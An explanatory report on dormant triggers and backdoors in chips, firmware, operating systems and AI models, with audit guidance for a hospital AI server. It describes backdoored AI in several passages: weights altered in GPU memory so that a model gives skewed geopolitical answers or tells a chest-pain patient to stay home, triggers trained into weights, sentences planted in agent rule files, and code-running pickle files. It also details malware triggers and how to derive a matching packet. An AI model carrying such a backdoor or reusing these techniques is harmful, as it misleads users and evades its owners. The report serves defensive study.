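# Dormant triggers in AI systems and devices: how they activate at power-on or on a signal, and how to check for them

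## What a dormant trigger is and what it needs to activate

A dormant trigger is a hidden condition in a computer system, which may be a date, a network message, a phrase in a document or a state of the machine. The system behaves normally until the condition becomes true, then does something its owner never approved, called the payload. The trigger can be in a program, a chip, an AI model or firmware, which is the software inside a device's own chips that runs before or beneath the operating system. The implant is the hidden code, circuit, model change or stored instruction that contains both the trigger and the payload, and it is dormant while it is present without visible effect. Backdoor is a broader term for any hidden way to make a system do what its owner has not approved.

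A dormant implant can activate when someone switches a device on, and it can activate on a signal. Either way, five conditions have to hold together:

1. The implant is still in the device. Nobody has erased, replaced or overwritten it.
2. A processor with power runs it.
3. The trigger reaches an input that the implant can read.
4. The condition tests true.
5. The payload has the permissions or connections it needs to do something.

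If any one of them fails, nothing happens. The list extends one from *Backdoors*, in which Thomas and Francillon (2018) hold that every backdoor needs four parts to work: an input source, a trigger, a payload and a privileged state (one that gives somebody access they should not have). Their model starts from a running system with the backdoor already inside. An auditor can't assume either condition, because the device may be off or an update may have wiped the implant, so the list here adds storage and power.

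In their scheme, the input source is the place a value comes from, such as a network connection or the system clock, not the value itself. An auditor who doesn't know the secret phrase can therefore still list every place it could come in.

### The condition as a formula

Thomas and Francillon treat the trigger as a function that returns true or false. Call it T, and let x stand for everything the system can read at a given moment: keystrokes, messages, sensor readings, the clock. Let N(x) be the normal behaviour and B(x) the hidden one. Then:

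The system does B(x) when T(x) = 1.

The system does N(x) when T(x) = 0.

A Polish passenger train had a real trigger based on the date. BadCyber's *Dieselgate, but for trains* (2023) describes how the train failed to run on 21 November 2022. Its computer reported a failed compressor, although mechanics found nothing wrong with it, and the pantographs, the arms that draw current from the overhead line, stayed down. Researchers found code in the computer that checked whether the day was at least 21, the month at least 11 and the year at least 2021. Here x is the date on the train's clock, and T(x) is 1 when all three conditions hold. B(x) is the false compressor fault, and N(x) is a train that runs.

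T(x) is 1 from 21 to 30 November and from 21 to 31 December, and it returns to 0 on 1 January, although whoever wrote the check presumably meant it to stay at 1 from 21 November 2021 onwards. In 2021 the train was out of service on all of those days because it had gone in for maintenance early, and it did not return until January 2022. It then ran normally for more than ten months with the implant inside.

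The arithmetic also shows why testing with ordinary inputs reveals a lot about N(x) but almost nothing about B(x). Someone who tried the train on a random day in 2022 had about a 6% chance (21 days in 365) of seeing the fault. Other triggers are much harder to hit by chance. One of the eleven real backdoors that Thomas and Francillon catalogue, in a Quanta router, opened an administrator's command line to anyone whose message began with seven particular characters. Seven random bytes match those characters about once in 72 quadrillion tries.

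T depends on the values the system reads, which may be wrong. For example, if the system's clock is a year slow, a date trigger activates a year late.

### Logic bombs, time bombs and their lookalikes

Two older terms, logic bomb and time bomb, describe many dormant triggers. NIST's *logic bomb*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute, defines the first as code that someone deliberately puts into software and that "will set off a malicious function when specified conditions are met". A time bomb is a logic bomb triggered by a date or elapsed time. MITRE's *CWE-511*, an entry in a public catalogue of software and hardware weaknesses, covers both and also lists counters and random-number generators as typical triggers. Random triggers make testing harder because the same test can pass one day and fail the next with nothing changed. The payload can be as mild as slower response times,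 which MITRE lists alongside crashes and deleted files.

In October 2003, a Unix administrator at Medco Health Solutions, an American pharmacy-benefit company, changed code on a company server so that it would run on their birthday in 2004. A programming error kept it from working. The administrator corrected the error and reset the code for their next birthday, but another Medco administrator found and disabled it a few months before that date.

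Several things resemble a dormant trigger without being one. Ordinary malware acts at once, so T(x) is 1 for every x, and anyone who runs the program and watches has a fair chance of catching it. Trial software that stops after thirty days does have a condition, as does pre-release software with an expiry date (which developers also call a time bomb), but the user knows about it. The user can also know about a remote-control feature if the manual describes it. Such a feature may be technically identical to a backdoor, since it listens for a message and then acts with high privileges. Thomas and Francillon separate the two by comparing the system its developer built with the system its user expects. Disclosed privileged access appears in both systems, while a backdoor appears only in the developer's.

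A programming mistake can also lie unnoticed for years until a rare input sets it off, and it differs from a planted trigger only in intent. Thomas and Francillon count a trigger as intentional if the code contains an explicit check that leads straight to the payload, as it does in all eleven of their real-world cases. If the payload is reached through a memory error, a planted flaw, which they call a deniable backdoor, is technically indistinguishable from an honest mistake. Evidence of intent then has to come from outside the program, for example from the version history, which shows who added a line and when. That kind of record exposed a failed attempt to plant a backdoor in the Linux kernel in 2003.

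The Polish trains are a different kind of hard case. Their manufacturer, Newag, had lost a maintenance contract for eleven of them to an independent workshop, SPS. In spring 2022 SPS finished the first overhaul and reassembled the train. Its computer reported that it was ready to run, but it did not run. SPS hired members of Dragon Sector, a Polish hacking team, who according to BadCyber found several locking conditions in the code of different trains. One disabled a train after it had spent at least ten days within the GPS coordinates of particular workshops, most of which were not Newag's. Another was triggered by the serial number of a replaced component, and a third by reaching one million kilometres. An undocumented sequence of button presses lifted the lock, until a software update removed that option. Newag blamed a "safety system", which does not appear in the 20,000-page maintenance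 manual. The team examined 29 trains and found undocumented functions in 24.

Newag denies that it programmed its trains to punish visits to other workshops. Spider's Web's *Polski producent pociągów pozywa hakerów. Firma ma tupet po tym co robiła* (2026) reports that Newag has sued the researchers and SPS in Warsaw and Gdańsk for more than 11 million złoty in total. The Polish competition authority has opened an inquiry.

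Whether an undisclosed lock of this sort is a logic bomb depends on the definition. NIST's definition requires the function to be "malicious", which depends on a motive that the company disputes. MITRE's fits more easily because it requires only code designed to disrupt the product's legitimate operation under some condition. Thomas and Francillon's definition of a backdoor fits badly, since the lock gives nobody access to anything. A better test for an auditor is whether the owner knew of the condition and agreed to it. The railway did not, so the lock belongs among the findings, however the courts rule.

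### The layers an auditor has to check

An implant can sit at any level of a machine. A server that runs an AI model can usefully be divided into six levels, which differ in what must happen before an implant there can act.

| Layer | What it is | What must happen first |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | The circuits themselves | Current flows through the circuit |
| Firmware | Software inside the device's own chips | The device gets power, sometimes only standby power |
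| Operating system | The software that shares out memory, files and network connections | Firmware loads it |
| Program | Any application, including the one that runs the model | A user, a schedule or the operating system starts it |
| Model weights | The numbers, fixed in training, that determine how the model responds to an input | A program loads them and computes with them |
| Harness | The software around the model that gives it memory, tools, permissions and a loop in which to act | A user or a schedule starts it |

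The operating system, programs, weights and harness are normally stored on a disk. Wiping the disk removes anything hidden in them, but anything hidden in firmware or chips remains.

A model's weights file is data and cannot start itself. How safe it is to open depends on the file format. PyTorch's *Safetensors* describes a format that holds only a short header and raw numbers, so loading the file cannot run code. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* explains that a file in the older pickle format is a list of instructions that the computer carries out as it reads the file, and these can include arbitrary code. A malicious payload in a pickle file can therefore run as the model loads, before anyone enters a prompt. Safetensors prevents this, but it does not remove a trigger that training has put into the weights themselves.

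Once a program has loaded the weights, a language model takes in text and produces text. On an isolated machine, with no network and no tools, it cannot contact anyone outside, whatever its output contains. It can still give a wrong answer to the person at the keyboard, which is enough for some payloads to cause harm. Isolation also doesn't block a trigger based on the date, because the machine has its own clock.

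The harness turns the model into something that can act. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an agentic large language model (LLM) as an LLM plus a harness. According to *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026), the harness controls, among other things, what text reaches the model, which tools it may call, where the system keeps its state and when the system stops. Of the five conditions, the harness therefore controls much of the third (inputs) and the fifth (permissions). It can also contain an implant. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) describes rule files that coding agents load at the start of every session. A sentence planted in such a file reaches the model each time, with no change to the weights.

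### Five questions for a hospital server

Suppose a hospital buys a server with AI chips, downloads an open-weight model (one whose developer has published its weights) and runs it as an agent that reads referral letters and drafts replies.

The hospital doesn't know whether there is an implant in storage, because it didn't write the firmware or the model, or make the chips.

In most layers of the system, a powered processor would run a dormant trigger day and night. The server probably contains a management controller, a small separate computer for remote administration that keeps running when the main machine is off. The model weights are an exception because they do nothing while the agent is stopped.

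A trigger can reach the model through the clock, which is always available, or through incoming letters. Anyone who can write to the hospital can put text in front of the model.

Would the condition test true? Watching the server won't answer this, because until the day it happens the staff see only N(x).

The hospital can limit what a payload in the weights does by restricting the agent's permissions. If the agent can only leave a draft for a clerk to check, the payload can produce a misleading letter and not much else. If the agent has a mailbox and write access to patient records, the same payload can send letters out or alter a chart. Those permissions don't constrain an implant in the firmware, because it runs beneath the software that enforces them. Its reach depends on which machines the server can connect to over the network and which can connect to it.

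## What runs when a device is switched on

A server runs a series of programs before anyone can log in, and each program loads the next. An implant in an early program can alter all the later ones, so an auditor checks them in the order they run. A machine also has the fewest defences at the start. Nick Peterson and Mohamed Al-Sharifi of the games company Riot Games, quoted by SoylentNews, say a computer at power-on is in "its most privileged state", with full access to all connected hardware. The firmware and operating system add restrictions afterwards.

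### From the first instruction to the loaded model

When the main processor receives power, it reads its first instructions from memory inside the chip. The manufacturer wrote these instructions at the factory. An ordinary update can't change them, so an implant in them would stay for the life of the chip. On many servers, this code checks the firmware's signature before running it, using a key that the manufacturer fixed in the chip's fuses (tiny links that an electric current permanently changes).

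Fuses are weaker against someone with physical access. TechRadar's *Voltage glitch unlocks 80GB on Nvidia's CMP 170HX* describes how a researcher called Kate disturbed the power supply of an NVIDIA graphics processor (GPU, the type of chip that runs most large AI models) as it started up. Kate could then write fuses that NVIDIA had designed to be unwritable. Kate only wanted to unlock memory on a cheap card, and used a circuit board designed by an AI model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

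The processor next runs the firmware, which is stored in a flash chip on the motherboard. Nearly all servers use firmware that follows a standard called UEFI. The firmware prepares the memory and attached hardware, then looks for a boot loader, a short program that copies the operating system's core, the kernel, into memory. An implant in the firmware can alter the boot loader or the kernel in memory at every start, without changing any file on the disk. Malware that loads before the operating system is called a bootkit.

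Once the kernel is running, it controls what every other program can see. It starts background services and scheduled jobs, and placing an implant among these takes no rare skill, since a single schedule entry can run a program at every start or on a chosen date. Ordinary malware on AI servers works at this level or just above it. Tom's Hardware's *Cryptomining malware used poetry to infect more than 3,400 servers, researchers say* describes a campaign whose victims mostly seem to run out-of-date versions of open-source AI services such as LiteLLM and Ollama.

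Finally, a service or a staff member starts the AI software, which copies the weights from the disk into the GPU's memory. The GPU also has its own start-up sequence. According to *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing*, a security processor inside the chip verifies firmware that comes with the driver, the program the operating system uses to control the GPU. Updating the driver can therefore also change the GPU's firmware.

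| Where the implant is | What it could do | After a restart | After a disk wipe and a new operating system | How to look for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First code in the chip | Accept firmware that it should reject | Still there | Still there | Inspect the chip; software can barely reach it |
| Firmware | Alter the boot loader or kernel at every start | Still there | Still there | Read the flash chip and compare it with a clean copy |
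| Boot loader | Load an altered kernel | Still there | Gone, though a new installation without a wipe may leave it | Check its signature and compare it with a clean copy |
| Kernel | Hide files and programs from the tools that list them | Still there | Gone | Start the machine from a clean external disk and compare the files |
| Services and scheduled jobs | Run a payload at each start or on a date | Still there | Gone, unless a backup restores it | List every entry and trace it to a known program |
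| AI software and weights | Give altered answers or misuse an agent's tools | Still there | Gone, unless staff download the same file again | Compare the files with the publisher's |
| Working memory only | Whatever the altered program could do | Gone | Gone | Examine the machine while it runs, because a restart destroys the evidence |

Wiping a disk does not replace the drive's firmware. The drive is a small computer, and this firmware carries out the wipe.

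### How a machine checks its own start-up

Three checks cover this sequence, all using hashes. A hash is a short number that a computer calculates from a file. Any change to the file almost certainly changes the hash.

Secure boot lets only signed code run. The developer calculates the hash of a boot loader and signs the hash with a private key. The firmware, which holds the matching public key, recalculates the hash and refuses to run the boot loader if the signature isn't valid for that hash. The boot loader then checks the kernel the same way.

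In measured boot, each stage hashes the next one before handing over to it and sends the hash to the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a protected component that stores keys and keeps a record of the start-up. Measured boot does not block anything from running.

In remote attestation, another machine, called the verifier, checks that record. The verifier sends a fresh random number, and the TPM signs the record and the number together and returns them. Without the random number, a compromised machine could resend a signed record from before it was compromised. The Trusted Computing Group, the industry body behind the TPM standard, lists three requirements for this method in *Attestation in the age of AI*: the vendor has to vouch for each device's identity before shipping it, the device has to produce signed claims in a standard format, and the verifier has to compare those claims with a policy.

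If a boot loader contained only the word "hello", SHA-256, a standard hash function, would turn it into 64 hexadecimal digits beginning with 2cf24dba. Capitalizing the first letter would flip a single bit, and the hash would then begin with 185f8db3.

The TPM folds each new hash into the value that it already holds:

new value = H(old value followed by new hash)

Here H is the hash function. Real values are too long to follow by hand, so this example uses a toy rule that multiplies the old value by 7, adds the new hash and keeps the last two digits. The record starts at 0.

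| Stage | Hash on a clean machine | Record | Hash with an altered boot loader | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Boot loader | 45 | 29 | 46 | 30 |
| Kernel | 83 | 86 | 83 | 93 |

The verifier receives 93 instead of the expected 86. Both machines have the same kernel, but the final value differs because it also depends on every stage before the kernel. The machine also sends a log of the separate hashes, which the verifier can use to identify the boot loader as the first stage that changed.

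The altered boot loader can't set the record back, because the TPM only lets it fold in more hashes. With the toy rule, it could still bring the record back to 86 by falsely reporting 76 for the kernel. With SHA-256, finding such a number would take about 2²⁵⁶ tries.

All of this assumes that the first measurement is accurate. Firmware that measures itself can be written to report any hash, so the chain has to begin in code that an attacker can't rewrite, ideally in the chip.

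None of the three checks catches malicious code with a valid signature. If somebody adds an implant to the firmware at the vendor before the vendor signs it, the signature is genuine and secure boot runs the code. The vendor publishes the hash of the file it shipped, implant included, so the TPM's record matches the reference and the verifier approves the machine. A stolen signing key also defeats secure boot, although attestation may still detect a hash that the vendor never published. A lock like the one in the Polish trains would pass all three checks if it came in the manufacturer's own signed software.

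### Flaws that let code in before the checks

An attacker without a signature needs a mistake in the start-up code itself. In October 2026 the TianoCore project disclosed one in EDK II, the open-source code from which most firmware companies build UEFI. The flaw, CVE-2026-97631, has a severity score of 9.5 out of 10. It affects servers that start over the network, fetching their boot loader from another machine instead of their own disk. During start-up, the firmware also accepts network error messages. It reserves 504 bytes for each one but doesn't enforce the limit, so a longer message can overwrite neighbouring memory and make the processor run an attacker's code (Infobae, *Investigadores de Google y Anthropic detectaron falla de seguridad*, 2026).

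That code runs before secure boot or measured boot has checked any part of the operating system, according to 24-ore's *Defekt kritik në firmware-in UEFI lejon ekzekutimin e kodit*, which summarises TianoCore's notice. The firmware in the flash chip does not change, so its hash is still correct.

The injected code disappears at the next restart, but the flaw stays until someone updates the firmware, and a single run may be enough to install a lasting implant. This reconciles two reports that differ on how long an attack would last. Infobae describes the injected code as running only once, while TechRadar's *Most data centers and servers on the planet could be vulnerable* warns that neither a new operating system nor a new drive would help.

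Machines that start only from their own disks are safe from this flaw, and TechRadar knew of no attacks that used it. Jesse Michael of the hardware-security firm Eclypsium explains in TecnoAndroid's *UEFI, falla da 9,5 su 10 in TianoCore EDK II* that an attacker also has to guess particular memory addresses, so an attack must fit each model, firmware version and configuration. In the same article, the security researcher HD Moore warns that a successful attacker could take over while the start-up code still has access to the TPM, and might break the disk encryption.

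The flaw's history suggests that people have trouble checking firmware thoroughly. It was in widely used public code for 16 years by most accounts, though *AI found 18-year-old EDK II flaw that can bypass Secure Boot* (Reyes, 2026) puts the figure at 18. Quarkslab's *PixieFAIL* describes nine flaws that the security company had already found in the same code's network functions. That discovery prompted several projects to test the code with random inputs, according to TecnoAndroid, but evidently none of them found this flaw. AI models at Anthropic and Google later found it independently, and Alex Matrosov of Anthropic and Dan Holmes-Mitra of Google reported it.

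TianoCore added the fix to its source code on 15 October, according to Clubic's *Une faille critique vieille de 16 ans menace des serveurs*, but firmware companies and then server makers have to pass it on. Reyes reported on 2 December that their updates were still arriving. Until the hospital has one, it can switch off network start-up on its server and lose very little, because the server has its own disk.

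Peterson and Al-Sharifi found a different failure on some motherboards from ASUS, Gigabyte, MSI and ASRock. Many devices can read and write a computer's memory without involving the main processor, and a hardware filter called the IOMMU limits which parts of memory each device can reach. On the affected boards, the firmware showed this protection as active although the IOMMU had not started properly. Someone who plugged in a malicious device could then change the memory before the operating system loaded. An auditor who read only the settings menu would record such a machine as protected.

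### The computers beside the main processor

The management controller, which stays on when the main machine is off, has its own processor, memory and firmware. Administrators can use it to install an operating system remotely and often to replace the UEFI firmware. An implant in the controller can survive a restart or a disk wipe and then put altered firmware back on the main machine.

These controllers have a poor security record. Researchers at NVIDIA examined one and found that its response times revealed usernames letter by letter. It also stored the encrypted passwords next to the keys that unlocked them, so the team could read all the usernames and passwords. Cyber Security News (2026) describes a flaw in AMI MegaRAC, a widely used controller firmware, that lets a remote attacker bypass the login. In June 2025, the American cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its catalogue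 of vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited, reportedly the first management-controller flaw on that list.

Another flaw could let an attacker alter the main firmware through the controller. On some Supermicro motherboards, the controller checks a firmware image before writing it to the flash chip. NVIDIA found in 2024 that the check would accept malicious images, and Supermicro released a fix in January 2025. Matrosov then found other ways to get past the check despite the fix, according to *Supermicro server motherboards can be infected with unremovable malware*. Owners who had installed the update would still have been exposed.

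AI servers often contain another computer, the data processing unit (DPU), which sits between the server and the network. It takes over networking, encryption and some security work from the main processor. In *Bootkit-in-front-of-a-bootkit*, Lyakhov and Michael, two Eclypsium researchers, report that they bypassed secure boot on NVIDIA's BlueField-3 DPU and built the first known bootkit for such a device. They could then attack the server's memory from the DPU.

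DPUs also host defences. NVIDIA's threat detector, DOCA Argus, runs on BlueField DPUs and analyses memory for signs of an attack on the AI software. Running the detector separately from the server protects it from malware there, but an attacker who controls the DPU controls the computer that the detector runs on.

### Changing a model's answers in memory

On 29 October 2026 Eclypsium published a demonstration of what such access could do to an AI model. The company's account, *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Garland, 2026), describes it as joint work with NVIDIA on how a compromised server could affect a model's reasoning without traditional security tools detecting it. The researchers changed the weights in the memory of a running machine. According to a CNN report carried by Scripps News, one altered model gave a vastly higher probability of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. Another model's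 output advised a user with chest pain to stay at home instead of going to hospital. The change took less than a minute, and the user had no sign of it.

To carry out the attack, an attacker generally needs to be on a network that reaches the DPU or the management controller, and certain security settings have to be off. An NVIDIA spokesperson told CNN that the company "did not identify anything the industry wasn't previously aware of" and that strong memory-access protections can block the attack. Eclypsium replied that how well such controls work depends on how their owners configure and use them.

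Both companies have a valid point. Joe FitzPatrick, a hardware-security instructor who reviewed the findings for CNN, called the attacks fundamentally the same as any other attack through direct memory access and saw no reason to doubt the results. The target is new, and the preconditions aren't unusual. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) covers two other attacks that took control of a computer's main memory through an NVIDIA graphics card. They worked only with the IOMMU off, which the article describes as the default firmware setting.

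Checking the weights file can't rule out a change to the copy in memory. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* points out that a computer needs direct access to the weights' values to calculate with them. A working copy therefore has to be in memory, whatever the state of the file. Restarting the model would load the clean file again, but an implant in the DPU could wait for its trigger and repeat the change.

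A careful alteration is much harder to notice than a crude one. *AI's hidden attack surface* (Osborne, 2026) cites a University of Toronto experiment in which flipping one bit in GPU memory cut a model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%. Staff would notice that failure within minutes, but they might never notice a model that gave bad advice only about chest pain. *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) quotes an Eclypsium report that suggests similarly narrow changes to models that write software, such as a bias towards weaker checks of security certificates.

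Confidential computing is one of two kinds of defence for weights in memory. It encrypts a program's memory while the program runs and treats the rest of the server as untrusted. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) lists system administrators and attached devices among the things that the processor side of the scheme does not trust, and a DPU is an attached device. In a GPU's normal mode, by contrast, the server can read and write the GPU's memory.

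The other defence is to detect the change. In *Hands Off*, Stojaczyk and Tinoco (2026) had a malicious software module rewrite a model's weights in GPU memory, and their company's sensor detected it by tracing each GPU operation back to the code that issued it. However, the company was testing its own product, and the attack came from a program on the server. A DPU that writes to memory directly might leave no GPU operations to trace.

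### An auditor's order of work

Microsoft and NVIDIA advise companies that run open-weight models to establish where a file came from before testing what it does. In a joint paper covered by Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026), they write, "No volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves." It makes sense to check firmware in the same order.

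1. **List every chip that runs code.** The list should include the main firmware, the management controller, any DPU, each GPU, the network cards and the drives, with a version number for each. It will be long: Eclypsium, which sells software for this job, counts dozens of components and thousands of program files in one AI server. The auditor should also note which of these components keep running through a restart.

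2. **Obtain reference hashes.** They should come from the component's manufacturer, through a different channel from the one that delivered the server. The hospital can make them a condition of purchase. If a manufacturer publishes none, a second server of the same model offers a weak substitute, because both may contain the same implant. Microsoft and NVIDIA recommend recording an unsigned model as an open risk, and an auditor can do the same with firmware that has no reference.

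3. **Compare.** Firmware with an implant can hand over a clean copy of itself when the operating system asks for one, so a reading taken directly from the flash chip is better evidence. The comparison should cover only the code, because the chip also stores settings that differ between machines and would cause a false positive. Many other mismatches turn out to be a version missing from the list. The auditor then checks that secure boot is on and that the IOMMU really works, using a test from within the operating system as well as the firmware's menu.

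4. **Check again after every update, repair or change of parts.** The hash should change when someone installs new firmware and at no other time. If it changes without an update, somebody has altered the code. If it stays the same after one, the update may have failed, or an implant may have blocked it. Cyber Security News recommends logging firmware changes together with attestation results, which lets the auditor match each new hash to a known event.

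## Which signals can activate a device or a waiting program

Comparing firmware with its reference hash shows which code will run at power-on, but a signal can arrive at any time after that, and on some devices even while the machine appears to be off. The signal works only if a receiver has power and is listening, so an auditor first needs to know which parts still have power.

### What stays powered when a machine is off

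| State | What has power | What a signal can do |
|---|---|---|
| No power: unplugged, with no charged battery | At most a coin cell that runs the clock | Nothing, unless the signal itself supplies energy |
| Off, but plugged in or with a charged battery | Standby circuits, often including the network card and, in a server, the management controller | Start the machine, or reach a small computer that is already running |
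| Sleep | The standby circuits and the working memory | Wake the machine with all its programs still in memory |
| Running but idle | Everything | Reach any program that reads input |

Unplugging a server prevents almost every signal from activating it. The exception is a signal that powers the chip receiving it, as a card reader's radio field powers a contactless bank card. The field works only over a few centimetres and supplies only enough energy for one small chip. A date trigger can also survive a power cut, because a coin cell battery keeps the machine's clock running. A program that checks whether a date has passed will still get the right answer when the machine next starts.

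An implant that exists only in working memory survives sleep but not a loss of power. It also survives hibernation, which copies the memory to the disk and restores it at the next start. The Windows fast startup feature saves the kernel in the same way at an ordinary shutdown, so on a machine that uses it, "restart" clears more than "shut down".

Wake-on-LAN is the standard way to switch on a computer over a network. The network card stays on standby power and checks each message for six bytes with the value 255, followed by the card's own hardware address repeated 16 times. The address is six bytes long, so the whole pattern is 102 bytes. When the card finds this pattern, the motherboard turns on the main power supply and the machine starts up as usual. Engineers call this message a magic packet, and the name now also covers any network message with a particular form that activates a waiting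 device or program.

The Wake-on-LAN pattern contains no secret. Messages on a local network carry their senders' hardware addresses, so any machine there can collect its neighbours' addresses and use them to switch those machines on. Routers don't normally pass wake messages in from outside, but an attacker who controls one machine inside the network can send them from there. Wake-on-LAN doesn't select a payload, but it can switch on a machine with an implant that runs at every start. It also means that a machine staff have switched off for the night may not stay off. An owner who doesn't need the feature can disable it in the firmware settings.

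A small battery cannot power an ordinary radio receiver for long. A receiver that draws 10 milliwatts would drain a common coin cell, which holds 0.675 watt-hours, in less than three days. A wake-up receiver uses less power because it leaves out most of the amplifiers and tuning circuits. It only compares the incoming signal with a short stored pattern and turns on the main radio when they match. In 2017, engineers at the University of California, San Diego, presented one that drew 4.5 nanowatts. The same coin cell holds enough energy to run it for 17,000 years, though the battery would go flat from age long before then. With so little amplification, such a receiver needs a stronger or closer transmitter. It is also hard to find by measuring current, because a draw of a few nanowatts is hard to distinguish from the ordinary leakage of a circuit board.

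### iPhones that kept transmitting after shutdown

Parts of a phone can keep running while its screen is dark. In *Evil Never Sleeps*, Classen, Heinrich and colleagues (2022) found that three radio chips in the iPhone 11, 12 and 13 could work without iOS, the phone's operating system: the Bluetooth chip, the near-field communication (NFC) chip for contactless payments, and the ultra-wideband chip, which measures the distance to a car that the phone can unlock.

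Which chips stayed on depended on how the phone shut down. After a user switched the phone off, its Bluetooth chip kept sending signals for Find My, Apple's system for locating lost devices. If the phone shut down because its battery was low, it kept enough charge to run Find My for slightly more than five hours and, if the user had set them up, payment cards and car keys for up to five hours.

The Find My signals stopped 24 hours after an ordinary shutdown, a limit Apple didn't tell users about. Each signal contains a public key, which changes every 15 minutes so that strangers can't follow the phone. The master key that generates these public keys stays in protected storage that the Bluetooth chip can't read, so iOS gave the chip 96 public keys at shutdown, enough for 24 hours.

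The Bluetooth chip accepted any firmware with a correct checksum, a number that reveals accidental damage but that anyone can recalculate. The NFC and ultra-wideband chips accepted only firmware with a valid signature. Classen and colleagues changed an instruction that stopped other software from writing to the Bluetooth chip's memory, corrected the checksum and loaded the modified firmware, which the chip ran. An attacker could use the same method to alter the code that runs while the phone is off, for example to send extra signals that let the attacker locate it.

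The researchers loaded the file on iPhones from which they had already removed Apple's restrictions. An attacker would need similar system-level access before the phone shut down, or a flaw that allowed an attack on the chip by radio. Find My offers little opening for a radio attack because it only transmits. But the chip can also receive, as it does in car-key mode, so altered firmware could listen for a signal while the phone is off. It could not record conversations, because sound passes through a processor that has no power in this state.

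Apple has since begun to replace the Broadcom chip with its own. The iPhone 17, released in 2025, uses Apple's N1 wireless chip, so the finding about the missing signature check applies to older phones. Classen and colleagues point out that a software update can't remove the wiring that lets a phone power each radio separately, and they suggest a physical switch that disconnects the battery.

### Programs that wait on a running machine

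An implant on a running server has power and a network connection all day. An ordinary network program opens a port, a numbered entry point for incoming messages, which anyone who scans the machine can find. A silent listener can receive signals without opening a port because it gets copies of passing packets from the operating system, as network-diagnosis tools do. On Linux, the kernel makes these copies before the machine's own firewall acts, so a packet can trigger the implant even if the firewall then rejects it.

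BPFDoor, a Linux backdoor in use since at least 2021, waits for a specific kind of network packet. According to Boesenach's Cloudflare article *From bytecode to bytes*, its main users are espionage groups based in China. It is named after the Berkeley Packet Filter (BPF), a part of the kernel that runs short filter programs on network traffic. BPFDoor installs its own filter, and the kernel passes it only matching packets. If a matching packet also contains the right password, BPFDoor opens a command line for the attacker.

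The trigger has become harder to spot as it arrives. Rapid7's *BPFdoor in Telecom Networks* (2026) describes a variant that receives it inside encrypted web traffic. Many organisations decrypt such traffic at the edge of their network and pass the contents, including the trigger, to an internal server. Equipment on the way often adds text to a web request, which moves everything after it. So the attackers pad the request to keep a marker at the 26th byte of the data that the implant checks.

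Rapid7's *Stealthy BPFDoor Variants are a Needle That Looks Like Hay* (April 2026) describes seven new variants, found by analysing nearly 300 samples, and explains how one of them can fail. For packets in IPv6, the newer version of the internet's addressing system, its filter is built for a header of exactly 40 bytes. If a packet has optional extra headers, the marker moves and the implant stays dormant.

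Several of these variants can relay a trigger. The first infected machine receives a packet that specifies a second machine, then sends that machine a new trigger as a ping. A trigger can therefore reach a server that is not accessible from the internet. In the hospital, an infected web server could relay the signal to the AI server if the internal network let the two communicate.

J-magic, a backdoor for Juniper routers, checks incoming packets for five patterns and activates if it finds any one of them. It exists only in memory, so a restart removes it, but companies seldom restart their routers. Lumen's *The J-magic show* traces the campaign from mid-2023 to at least mid-2024 and finds that about half of the targeted routers seemed to be gateways for remote access to a company's network.

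SLEEPWALKER, a Windows backdoor that the malware researcher Dominik Reichel described in August 2026, is a fake copy of the system library dpapi.dll. Xakep's *Windows-бэкдор Sleepwalker «спит» в памяти, пока не получит специальный сетевой пакет* (2026) explains that an attacker places it in the same folder as ERAAgent.exe, part of a management program from the security company ESET. ERAAgent.exe then loads the fake because Windows usually looks for library files, which hold shared code, in a program's own folder before the system folder. The attacker needs administrator rights to put the file there, so SLEEPWALKER is a way to keep access to a machine rather than to break in.

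PolySwarm's *SLEEPWALKER* (2026) reports that the implant's only built-in task is a five-byte command to watch every network connection for a trigger. Its other tasks arrive in the trigger packet as a short program, written in a command language with 23 instructions that can schedule tasks, move data and run code in memory. TechRadar's *New Windows malware lays dormant until a custom command activates it* goes too far in stating that the implant has no malicious code, because the file already contains the code that carries out the attacker's instructions.

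Nobody knows whether anyone has used SLEEPWALKER in an attack. Reichel had one sample, uploaded to the malware database VirusTotal in 2025, and TechRadar lists no confirmed victims. Better evidence exists that attackers have used similar tools. ESET's *China-aligned FishMonger updates its arsenal, targets governments in Asia and Latin America* (2026) describes a Windows backdoor whose kernel driver detects special data in a packet and redirects the traffic to a hidden port. ESET recorded activity by this backdoor family in 2023 and 2024, mainly against governments in Honduras, Taiwan, Thailand and Pakistan. QiAnXin XLab's *MystRodX* describes another backdoor, which an attacker can wake with a ping or a DNS query (a request to look up an internet address by name). This backdoor's settings also include an activation time.

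### From a filter to a packet that passes it

Anyone who obtains a copy of a filter can read its conditions. Boesenach has seen BPF filters of more than 200 instructions that would each have taken an analyst at least a day to read. Boesenach's tool, filterforge, does the work in seconds. The published example is a 16-instruction BPFDoor filter with two paths that accept a packet.

| What the filter checks | IPv6 path | IPv4 path |
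|---|---|---|
| Packet type | Bytes 12–13 indicate IPv6 | Bytes 12–13 indicate IPv4 |
| Protocol | Byte 20 indicates UDP | Byte 23 indicates UDP |
| Split packets | No check | Rejects every piece except the first |
| Destination port | Bytes 56–57 contain 53 | The port field, wherever the header ends, contains 53 |

UDP sends single messages without first setting up a connection. The tool starts at the first instruction and follows both outcomes of every condition, dropping each path that ends in rejection. It then picks the shortest remaining path, which here is the IPv6 path and uses seven of the 16 instructions.

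Next, the tool treats every byte of the packet as an unknown and turns each check on the path into an equation. If bₙ is the value of byte n, counting from zero, the equations are:

b₁₂ = 134 and b₁₃ = 221 (IPv6)

b₂₀ = 17 (UDP)

b₅₆ = 0 and b₅₇ = 53 (port 53)

Z3, a solver from Microsoft, finds values that satisfy all the equations, along with a few rules that make the packet valid. The other bytes can have almost any value, and most are zero in the finished packet. These equations are simple enough to solve by eye, but in a longer filter, one instruction may do arithmetic on a value loaded much earlier, which a solver can track. Analysts also use solvers on whole programs, where the number of paths is a much bigger problem.

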